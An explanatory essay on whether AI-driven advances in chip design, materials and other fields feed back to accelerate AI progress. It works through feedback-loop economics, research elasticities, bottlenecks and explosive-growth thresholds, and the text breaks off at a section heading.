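# Measuring whether AI-driven progress in chips, materials and science speeds up AI

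## The claim, and the links that must hold for it to be true

Artificial intelligence now helps engineers design computer chips and run the factories that make them, and it helps scientists search for materials and prove theorems. AI in turn depends on chips, electricity and mathematics, so better AI may lead to advances in another field that may then improve AI further. Some forecasters expect such feedback loops to accelerate AI progress. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the loop for chips. More chips run more AI workers, which help make chips and earn revenue that pays for still more of them.

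AI inputs are the resources AI progress depends on: the number and quality of chips, electricity, algorithms, data and research labour. The quantity of computation has mattered most so far. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs rose about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. The product of these two rates is close to fivefold a year, which suggests that most of the growth came from higher spending and a smaller part from better hardware.

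Progress in other fields can improve these inputs in several ways. A better chip design yields more computation per dollar or per watt. New materials may let factories make better chips. Advances in energy matter because the largest AI data centres now need almost a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. Mathematics and computer science can supply algorithms that do the same job in fewer steps. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* covers these algorithmic gains along with better data and training techniques, all of which let a model reach the same ability with less computation. Such gains can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so extra computing power alone does not account for the rise.

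### Three loops and their time lags

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves and how long the improvement takes to feed back into AI development.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although developers can improve an already trained model much faster.

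In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The chips get better while the number of factories stays the same. Factories need months to adopt a new technology, and then many more months to produce enough new chips to matter.

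In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and so more chips. A new factory takes years.

These lags vary a good deal. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, but an improved ASML machine has to be built and installed first. Basic materials science is further upstream still, and Forethought treats it as part of the chip technology loop, with sometimes very long lags. Energy doesn't fit neatly into any of the three loops. Cheaper or more plentiful power lets operators run more chips, but AI benefits only as fast as construction allows, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

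Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while hardware has to wait for manufacturing and construction. This lag also limits how much a loop can accelerate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once round a loop its generation time. He shows that if that time never falls below a fixed minimum, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however much each round adds, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. Forethought expects AI to shorten the lags as it improves, which is plausible for design work but less so for construction work such as pouring concrete.

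### How a chip gets made

Much of the evidence about AI and hardware concerns one stage or another of chip-making, and the stage matters. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, divide the process into thirteen. (EDA is electronic design automation, the software that engineers use to design chips.)

A company first decides what the chip is for and sets targets for its power, performance and area (PPA). These targets trade off against each other because a faster circuit tends to use more power or take up more silicon. Architects then decide on the overall plan, including how many computing units the chip has, how much memory sits near them and how wide the connections are.

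Next, engineers write the circuit as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between small storage cells, called registers, at each tick of the chip's clock. In a typical modern chip that combines many functions, only 20–30% of this code is custom, and the company licenses or reuses the rest.

Engineers then try to show that the circuit does what it should, a step called verification. They simulate the circuit on millions of randomly generated inputs, and for critical parts they use software to prove that a property holds for every possible input. Verification is the largest job in chip design. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total project effort, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents in chip design, puts it at over 60% of the design cycle. When the tests cover enough and no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the code.

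Software tools then turn the code into a physical layout. Synthesis software converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. According to *How a chip is designed*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the software first produces generic gates, then replaces each with a real component that the chosen factory can make. Physical design tools assign regions of the chip to its main blocks, place millions of components and route the wires. Final checks confirm that signals arrive on time, that power use stays within its limit and that the layout meets the factory's rules. The company then sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

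The factory uses the layout to make masks, the patterns through which light prints the circuit, and spends three to four months taking silicon wafers through thousands of steps. Engineers then test the chips. The first version rarely goes into production. A corrected version usually needs new masks, which cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced set, and adds months to the schedule. Manufacturers then build the chips into boards and servers and slowly increase production to full volume.

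AI can help at nearly all of these stages, but the parts it doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If verification takes 60% of a design cycle and AI makes all the other design work instantaneous, the cycle shortens by 40%, and the months in the factory don't change.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, surveyed chip-design systems built on language models and found one from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. A chip whose design began with the help of the 2025 systems would barely have reached data centres by late 2026, if at all. The lack of a visible effect from these tools is therefore weak evidence against the loop, and they must have contributed little to any acceleration in AI so far.

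### Five links

The simplest loop has two arrows: better AI makes AI research more productive, and more productive research makes better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that neither is automatic. AI may improve at general tasks without improving at the research activities that hold progress back, and more research output may not yield better systems. A loop that passes through another field has more places to fail. For the claim to be true, five things must hold:

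1. AI causes an advance in the field.
2. People adopt the advance.
3. The advance improves an AI input.
4. That input is one that limits AI.
5. AI progress rises as a result.

The strength of a loop is how much further AI progress one unit of AI progress causes after passing once round. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it is the product of the strengths of the links. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in output for a 1% change in input. If each of five links had an elasticity of 0.5, the loop's strength would be about 0.03. If any link were zero, the loop's strength would be zero.

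**AI causes an advance.** A fair test of this link compares AI with the best existing method on the same problem, given equal time and computing power. The link fails if ordinary optimisation software or a human team does as well with the same resources. Counts of papers and products, such as the 115 systems that Liu and colleagues surveyed, are weak evidence because they mainly measure effort.

**People adopt it.** Chip design is a series of handoffs, and Liu and colleagues point out that a result that succeeds at one stage may not be accepted at the next. In their example, an AI agent optimises a netlist, but if a check finds that the new netlist no longer behaves like the original, it can't go on to layout and the gain is lost. A chip in volume production that still contains the AI's work would be good evidence of adoption. The link breaks if the result stays in a paper, or if engineers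 redo it by hand before tape-out.

**The advance improves an AI input.** Suppose AI helps to design an AI chip that performs 20% more computation per watt. Data centres that install it can train or run more AI on the same electricity, which can in turn speed up AI progress. Now suppose AI finds a drug that cures a common disease. The advance is real, doctors adopt it, and it may be worth far more to humanity than the chip, but it supplies no computation, power, algorithms or data to AI developers. In the diagrams that Cunningham and colleagues draw, capabilities like this "dangle", meaning that an arrow leads to them from AI and none leads back. A better chip for a washing machine also dangles. Researchers can test for this link by measuring the advance in units that AI developers would recognise, such as computation per dollar or months saved in bringing an AI chip to market.

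The drug could still speed up AI indirectly. Its sales might enrich the AI company that helped to find it, and the company might spend the money on chips. Cunningham and colleagues model economic loops of this sort and expect the larger ones to be slower. But anything that earns money could have the same effect, so this is no reason to single out drug discovery. 80,000 Hours gives electric light as an example of a valuable technology that sets off no self-sustaining loop, because people stop buying lights once they have enough.

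**The input limits AI.** A bottleneck is a slow input that limits overall progress however much the other inputs improve. Suppose a job needs two processes of 50 days each, one after the other. If AI makes one of them ten times faster, the job takes 55 days instead of 100. Even if AI makes that process infinitely fast, the job still takes 50 days. Chan and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including computation for experiments, training data, tasks that resist automation and long training runs. They judge the evidence on computation mixed. On data, they cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. If data were the limit, better chips would speed up AI less than their specifications suggest. Evidence for this link would be that developers pay heavily for more of the input and that those who get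 more of it progress faster. Evidence against it would be chips sitting in a warehouse because there isn't enough electricity to run them.

**AI progress rises.** A measure of AI ability, or of the cost of reaching a given ability, should improve faster than it otherwise would have, by about the expected amount and after the expected lag. It is hard to estimate how fast the measure would have improved otherwise. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced then. The faster rise coincides with a change in software, so a chip loop isn't needed to explain it.

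A flat trend can mislead in the other direction by hiding a real contribution from AI. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows about 50% a year while designers' productivity grows about 20%, so the effort needed to design each new generation grows about 25% a year. AI design tools might only keep chip design on its usual schedule. AI progress would then have slowed without them, but no graph would bend upward.

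### Level gains, growth gains and acceleration

A level gain raises performance once, while a growth gain raises the rate at which performance keeps improving. The two are hard to tell apart in data. Suppose a field's performance index starts at 100 and grows 50% a year, close to the recent pace for AI chip performance per dollar, and that AI could help in three different ways.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
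|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
| Level gain: 20% extra, once, in year 1 | 100 | 180 | 270 | 405 | 608 |
| Growth gain: 60% a year instead of 50% | 100 | 160 | 256 | 410 | 655 |
| Acceleration: 50%, then 60%, 70% and 80% | 100 | 150 | 240 | 408 | 734 |

The field with the level gain stays 20% ahead of the unaided field permanently, a lead equal to about five months of ordinary progress. In year 3 the three versions with AI are within five points of each other, so a single measurement that year would not be enough to tell them apart. The accelerating field looks the least impressive of the three for the first two years.

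Level gains can raise the growth rate if they recur. For example, a new 20% gain every year would raise annual growth from 50% to 80%. Whether gains can recur depends on how much room for improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy calculations on an AI chip. If a kernel already uses the chip at 50% efficiency, even the best conceivable AI can at most double its speed.

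This distinction helps separate four claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that AI speeds up a field, which requires only a real advance and would hold for the drug. A closed loop requires the advance to feed back into AI. This is not new, and Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips have long powered better chip design tools. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from this ordinary feedback to full automation of AI research, and that some assume full automation guarantees an explosion.

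A closed loop can run for ever without raising the growth rate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) shows this with a toy system that puts a tenth of its output back in as input. At first, 200 units of input produce 20 of output, so two go back in and inputs grow 1%. If 400 units of input later produce 40 of output, growth is still 1%. Growth accelerates only if output grows faster than input. If 400 units instead produce 80, eight go back and growth is 2%, and if 800 then produce 320, it is 4%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of technological and economic loops overcomes diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

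A loop can get stronger and still be far too weak to sustain acceleration, as it might be if its strength doubled from a tenth to a fifth. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops in AI development are in roughly this position, apparently strengthening but still too weak for AI to accelerate without growing outside inputs. A loop can also weaken after a strong start. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that a system needs, progress may surge until the neglected ones become the bottleneck, and then slow. They call this a growth spurt, and while it lasts it would look like sustained acceleration.

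## How strong the loop must be for progress to accelerate

Whether a feedback loop accelerates progress depends on two opposing forces. Better AI adds research effort, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, traces this framing to a 2019 chapter by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which a single number determines which force is stronger. The working paper instead models several research fields that help one another, in an economy that pays for the research. It derives a condition for explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising until, in the equations, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy would get that far, so "explosive" is best read as "accelerating until it reaches some limit outside the model".

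### One field that improves itself

Let A be the level of technology in a field, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant, the basic assumption is:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

The exponent β measures diminishing returns. When A doubles, the growth rate achieved by the same researchers falls by half if β is 1, but by only 13% if β is 0.2. For any β above zero, a fixed research effort keeps improving the technology, but at a falling percentage rate.

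A technology can also add to its own research effort, as software does when it lets the same chips run more AI programmers. Suppose β is 1 and each 1% rise in A adds 0.5% to research effort. When A doubles, research effort rises by 41%, but research becomes twice as hard, so the growth rate falls by 29%. The loop makes progress faster than it would otherwise be, but progress still slows down. It would accelerate only if each 1% rise in A added more than β% to research effort.

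### Two fields, then many

A spillover is the effect of progress in one field on the rate of progress in another. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in the other by 0.5%. Let β be 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, where each β includes any speedup from a field's own progress. Each field would slow down on its own.

If software is 1% better than it would otherwise have been, chip research runs 0.5% faster. Chips then move ahead of their old path until the added difficulty of improving them cancels the added speed. With a β of 0.2 for chips, this happens when they are 2.5% ahead (0.5 / 0.2). Software research then runs 1.25% faster, and since β for software is 1, software ends up 1.25% ahead. The initial 1% lead has grown to 1.25%, and the next round starts from there. With spillovers of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the lead would fall to 0.8% after one round and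 keep shrinking.

The strength of this loop is the product of two ratios, each of which is a spillover divided by the β of the field that receives it. It is above 1 exactly when the product of the two spillovers is greater than the product of the two β values.

The growth rates lead to the same condition. Software accelerates when the boost from chips (0.5 times chip growth) is greater than the drag from its own diminishing returns (1 times software growth), so chips must grow more than 2 times as fast as software. Chips accelerate when 0.5 times software growth is greater than 0.2 times chip growth, so chips must grow less than 2.5 times as fast as software. Both therefore accelerate when chip growth is between 2 and 2.5 times software growth, and once the ratio is in that range it stays there. If the spillovers are 0.4 instead of 0.5, both can't accelerate at once, because chips would have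 to grow more than 2.5 times as fast as software and also less than 2 times as fast.

With many fields, there is a spillover for every pair, and these form a table called the feedback matrix. Applying the matrix to any set of improvements, one for each field, gives the improvements they cause. As this calculation is repeated on its own results, the mix of improvements eventually settles down, and each round multiplies all of them by the same factor, called the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Growth is explosive if that factor is above 1. A field that receives help from AI but returns none, like the drug research in the earlier example, can't raise that factor however fast the field advances.

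### The condition for a whole economy

To apply this, Davidson and colleagues use four sectors in which AI can do work: the production of goods and services, software research, hardware research and research on technology in general. The automation share f is the fraction of tasks in a sector that AI performs in place of people. Growth is explosive if:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Y, S, H and A stand for the four sectors, in that order, and 1−α is labour's share of national income.

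To see how the formula works, suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1%. Output rises by fY% once investment in ordinary machinery has caught up, and the extra output pays for more chips to run AI workers on. Software research rises by fS%, which makes software fS/βS% better and lets the same chips run more AI workers. Hardware works the same way. The contribution from general technology is also divided by 1−α, because a more productive economy builds more machinery, which raises output again. If the four contributions add up to more than 1%, the initial increase in AI workers leads to a larger one.

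The calibration uses βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and 1−α = 0.6. The weight of each sector is then 1 for goods, 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.54 for general technology. Three different patterns of automation bring the total to 1:

| Sector | Weight | 13.3% of tasks everywhere | 16.7% of software and hardware research | 20% of hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
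| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| General technology | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop strength | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These thresholds of about 13%, 17% and 20% are surprisingly low, and hardware is the reason. It supplies two-thirds of the loop's strength even when AI automates every sector equally. With these values, automating a task in hardware research counts five times as much as automating one in the production of goods. (The authors' plain-language summary puts the ratio at about ten, which doesn't match the formula.)

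Automation can raise growth substantially before it reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. An economy just above the threshold might still take many decades to reach explosive growth.

They also run a simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, in which output becomes infinite within six years. It assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. With the β values above, software contributes exactly 1 to the loop's strength and the other sectors contribute 0.33, for a total of 1.33. That margin is thin, because if βS were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would fall to about 1 and output would no longer become infinite. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, which are the main objection to the approach.

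### Is hardware research really that productive?

The value βH = 0.2 comes from the history of transistor density. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in several industries, including semiconductors. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years (Moore's law), which is growth of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of more than thirty chip and equipment companies and dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

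If density grew at a steady 35% a year while research effort rose 6.8% a year, then research must have been getting 6.8% harder each year. Each 1% increase in density therefore made further progress about 0.2% harder (6.8 / 35 = 0.19). Each doubling of density raised the research effort needed for steady growth by only about 15%, which is a very favourable return by the standards of other fields. People usually cite this study as evidence that ideas are running out, because keeping Moore's law going came to require 18 times as much research as in 1971.

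The estimate depends on which companies' research spending is counted. Under the narrowest definition, effort rose eightfold rather than 18-fold, which would make βH about 0.14 and the loop even stronger. Bloom and colleagues also list spillovers from other sectors among the things that could distort their calculation. If chip-makers benefited from advances in optics or software that they didn't fund, their research looks more productive than it was, so the true βH is higher and the loop is weaker.

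A more basic problem is that AI developers buy computation, which depends not only on transistor density but also on memory, the connections between chips, electricity and price. Bloom and colleagues mention performance per watt and cost as alternative versions of Moore's law, but use the transistor count because it is the original and best-known version. That is a good reason in a study of whether ideas get harder to find, but a weaker one when the number accounts for two-thirds of a forecast about AI.

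Ordinary growth rates could nearly triple the hardware threshold. As noted earlier, Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year, and Wong and colleagues found that design effort grew 25%. If total research effort on AI hardware has also grown 25% a year, βH is about 0.56. AI would then have to do 56% of hardware research to produce an explosion through that sector alone, or 23% of tasks across the whole economy. This isn't a good estimate, because design effort is only part of hardware research and the record covers only a few years.

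Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and that things like equipment make up the rest. If those other inputs didn't grow, the 20% threshold for hardware would rise to 33%. The past rate also may not continue. Forethought expects returns to fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, and notes that experts believe the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits.

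### How uncertain is βS?

Software has a shorter and messier record. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, 1/β, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return and βS are both 1.

The tripling of efficiency is one of several estimates they collect, and the others give quite different values of βS. If research effort triples each year, βS is 2.7 when efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, an estimate for small models. It is 1.2 with 2.5-fold growth, the same study's estimate for the largest models, and about 0.5 with tenfold growth, an estimate that covers all the software used to build a model. The figure for research effort is also uncertain, because it rests partly on counts of total staff, who aren't all researchers, and leaves out a recent surge in the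 computing power that laboratories devote to AI coding.

Estimates for older kinds of software are no more consistent. Forethought reports estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for a class of problem-solving programs. β is the inverse of these numbers, so it ranges from 1.25 for chess down to about 0.3 for the problem-solving programs.

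The value of βS hardly matters for the economy as a whole. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.7 only moves the across-the-board threshold from about 12% to 14%, because hardware makes up most of the sum. But βS determines whether a loop through software alone can set off an explosion. If βS is 0.5, AI would have to do half of all software research to set one off. If βS is above 1, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

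The uncertainty also affects the most recent attempt to test the condition. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points when the effective computation behind a model (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of 2.7. With a return to research of 1, acceleration sustains itself if each index point adds at least 15% to research productivity, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. They estimate that each point adds about 9%, taking at face value a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic engineers reported after a 16-point gain, so they conclude that the loop is still too weak. But if βS were 0.5, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably much too high, and a lower figure would support their conclusion.

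### Can anyone observe an automation share?

Davidson and colleagues write that the labour share, the returns to research and the automation share are all observable. The labour share is in the national accounts, but the automation share is much harder to measure than they suggest.

Weighting tasks by cost would measure automation better than counting the tasks in a job that AI does, because some tasks matter more than others. An AI system that did half of the verification on a chip project would matter far more than one that wrote all the documentation. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. The automation share in hardware research would then be roughly the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no data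 on this spending even for AI laboratories, which attract far more scrutiny than chip companies.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied automation in the American economy since 1950. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". On their main estimates, machines had taken over 33% of tasks in private business by 1950 and 81% by 2023, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. When they halved the rate of automation to test the result, that gap shrank to 0.1 points. An error of a factor of two in fH would be just as serious here, since it could put the hardware loop on either side of the threshold.

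### The bottleneck objection

The low thresholds rest on an assumption about how tasks combine, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Under this assumption, if AI does a fifth of the tasks, 1% more AI effort adds 0.2% to output no matter how much AI effort there already is. Increasing the number of AI workers on those tasks from a million to a billion would therefore still raise output a good deal.

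Jones and Tonetti think this is wrong, because the remaining tasks hold everything back. They call those tasks weak links. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Cobb–Douglas sets it at 1. Below 1, every task is essential, and no amount of one can replace the rest. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of:

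(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Suppose thinking and experiments each make up half of a research project's cost, so that s is 1/2, and let σ also be 1/2. The formula then gives 2, which means that unlimited thinking only doubles the output. Similarly, if a job consists of two consecutive 50-day processes, speeding up one of them without limit only halves the length of the job.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. If σ is 1/2, infinite productivity on all software tasks would raise output by about 2%. The gain would be about 50% for all mental work that a person could do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. These figures are very sensitive to σ. For mental work, the gain is 14% if σ is 0.25 and 238% if σ is 0.75. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3.

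Hardware research alone, with βH at 0.2 and σ at 1/2, illustrates the effect on a feedback loop. In this example, AI does half of the tasks and a fixed number of people do the other half. The effective automation share is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI effort rises by 1%.

| AI effort (start = 1) | Total research effort (start = 1) | Effective automation share | Loop strength |
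|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0% | 0 |

The loop starts far above the threshold but no longer accelerates progress by the time AI effort has quadrupled. AI does half of the tasks throughout, but it becomes so plentiful in those tasks that adding more hardly helps. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and accept that such bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI.

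They reply that the set of automated tasks won't stay fixed. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, people can concentrate on the ones that remain, and the dampening never becomes strong enough to stop progress from accelerating. In the example above, the fraction of tasks that AI does must rise from 50% to 83% to keep the loop at the threshold while AI effort grows from 4 to 100 times its starting level. To keep the effective share at its original 50%, AI would have to do 91% of tasks by then. Automating tasks that quickly is demanding, but hardly absurd for a technology that keeps gaining new abilities. Still, 13% automation is a misleading target, because with weak links, whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the automated share rises and can't be judged from its level at one moment.

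The history that Jones and Tonetti reconstruct gives this reply some support. They estimate that at least 87% of the productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. So the spread of automation to new tasks has kept weak links from holding back growth, but it has not made growth explode. When they project their model forward with automation continuing at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. But if people must always do some of the last few tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that nearly all the weak links must be removed before growth accelerates. He gives the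 example that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

For AI research, the most likely weak link is computing power for experiments. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other development work rather than final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If extra researchers are of little use without extra chips, automating the researchers will achieve much less than the Cobb–Douglas formula implies. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative price of research labour and computing power to estimate how far labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare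 the results. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Some improved algorithms may also help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they have outpaced the available computing power, so software progress without more chips eventually stops producing better AI. Both bottlenecks weaken the software loop but make hardware progress more valuable, because chips become the scarce input. An economist who doubts that software progress alone can become explosive therefore has more reason to care whether AI speeds up chip-making.

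### Delay, and the route into the next system

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold in a different way, using a quantity modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. This recursive reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment into the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder (not the elasticity of substitution). Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

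When AI feeds only into software research, this is nearly the same as fS/βS. It adds χ to account for losses that an automation share can miss. For example, if AI does a third of the work on a chip and engineers discard half of AI's work before tape-out, only the other half contributes to the loop.

Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement returns as faster research. The delay doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, but it limits how quickly the extra progress can grow. The growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, which Burtsev assumes, an initial improvement could double in size every ten months at best. With a three-year delay, more like that of a loop through new chips, each doubling would take at least five years. Hardware may have the lowest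 β in the calibration, but it also has some of the longest lags, which the formula of Davidson and colleagues leaves out.

The reproduction number also changes over time. If a research approach has a limit, σ rises as the limit gets closer, and the number eventually falls below 1 again. Burtsev's simulations show this happening even in the fastest scenario. In a scenario where the number never reaches 1, feedback still shortens the time to an illustrative level of broadly competent AI from 24 years to about 21, and the time to a much higher level from 96 years to 74. These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

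The speed of progress doesn't show whether the reproduction number is above 1. More spending speeds up research without changing the number, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold grows too slowly to notice. The number also depends on what is counted as part of the system. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and 0.4 of each one's gains pass to the other. Neither would accelerate alone, but the pair has a combined number of 1.1. A study of a single company could therefore find a number below 1 even when the number for the wider system is above 1.

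### Forethought's probabilities

Forethought gives rough odds, for each of the three loops, that progress would accelerate once AI does all the work of improving AI, if regulation and other human obstacles don't intervene. It measures this with r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and in the simplest case r is 1/β. When several loops run together, their r values add up, much as the terms do in the condition for the whole economy.

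| Loop | Forethought's view of r | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | Sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | Sum of the three | 90% |

The chip technology estimate starts from an r of about 5, equivalent to a βH of 0.2. That figure comes from an earlier report by Davidson, the working paper's lead author, so it isn't an independent check. Forethought cuts it to 3 to allow for inputs other than human thought, roughly doubles it because better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained, and then reduces it to about 4 because easy ideas run out. The argument for chip production is that doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so any improvement in the robots themselves pushes r above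 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

An r of 4 is far above 1, so a probability of only 65% must include a large discount for the chance that the historical record is a poor guide. Forethought gives physical limits as one reason for caution. Another is that its estimates could all be wrong for the same reason. If experiments limit the pace of research and extra intelligence adds little, every loop is weaker than it looks. Forethought's figure of 75% for the software and chip technology loops together reflects this shared risk. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them sufficed would be about 83%, before counting any help they give each other.

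## What the economics of general purpose technologies tells us to look for

Nobody has good figures for the share of chip research that AI does, so it is hard to test the condition for explosive growth directly. Another approach is to compare AI with older technologies such as steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors. Economists call these general purpose technologies, meaning that many sectors use them, they improve for decades, partly because of what those sectors do with them, and they prompt further invention in those sectors. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) sets out the standard model of how they develop, which suggests several things to look for in AI.

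### Feedback that runs both ways

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one company makes the core technology and many sectors build products on it. For example, a better chip makes it more worthwhile to write ambitious software, and that software makes customers willing to pay for a better chip. The two economists call this innovational complementarity.

In a simplified version with one user, a chip-maker improves its chips to level z, and an AI developer improves its software to level t. Together they earn 24 for each level of chips, 24 for each level of software, and a further z × t because good software is worth more on a good chip. They split the earnings equally. The chip-maker spends z² on its improvements, and the developer spends t².

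The chip-maker's best choice depends on what it expects the developer to do. Raising z by one level adds 12 + t/2 to its half of the earnings and costs about 2z, so it should stop at z = 6 + t/4. The developer faces the same problem and should stop at t = 6 + z/4. These two reaction curves slope upwards because each company invests more when the other does. They cross where z and t are both 8, and each company then makes a profit of 160.

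The chip-maker has no reason to go up to level 9 alone, because its profit would fall by 1 while the developer's would rise by 16. If the two companies agreed to maximise their joint profit, both would go to level 24 and make 288 each, much more than they make now. Without such an agreement, each underinvests because half of what its work earns goes to the other.

The feedback in this example is weak. Suppose a new design method makes it worthwhile for the chip-maker to go 3.75 levels higher, whatever the developer does. The developer responds with better software, which justifies a slightly better chip, and so on until chips settle at level 12 and software at level 9. Chips have gained 4 levels, but only 0.25 of that came from the loop. The loop's strength is the product of the two slopes, 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06. So a technology can have feedback in both directions and still settle down,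 because the feedback is far too weak to cause acceleration.

A single company that owned both businesses would keep all the gains. Its reaction curves would be twice as steep, and the loop four times as strong. An AI developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, may therefore have a stronger loop than one that buys them.

Having many user sectors creates a further problem. A sector that prompts an improvement in the core technology also helps all the others, but it can't charge them for it. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) explain in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that weak incentives in one sector can therefore reduce invention throughout the system.

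### Four signs

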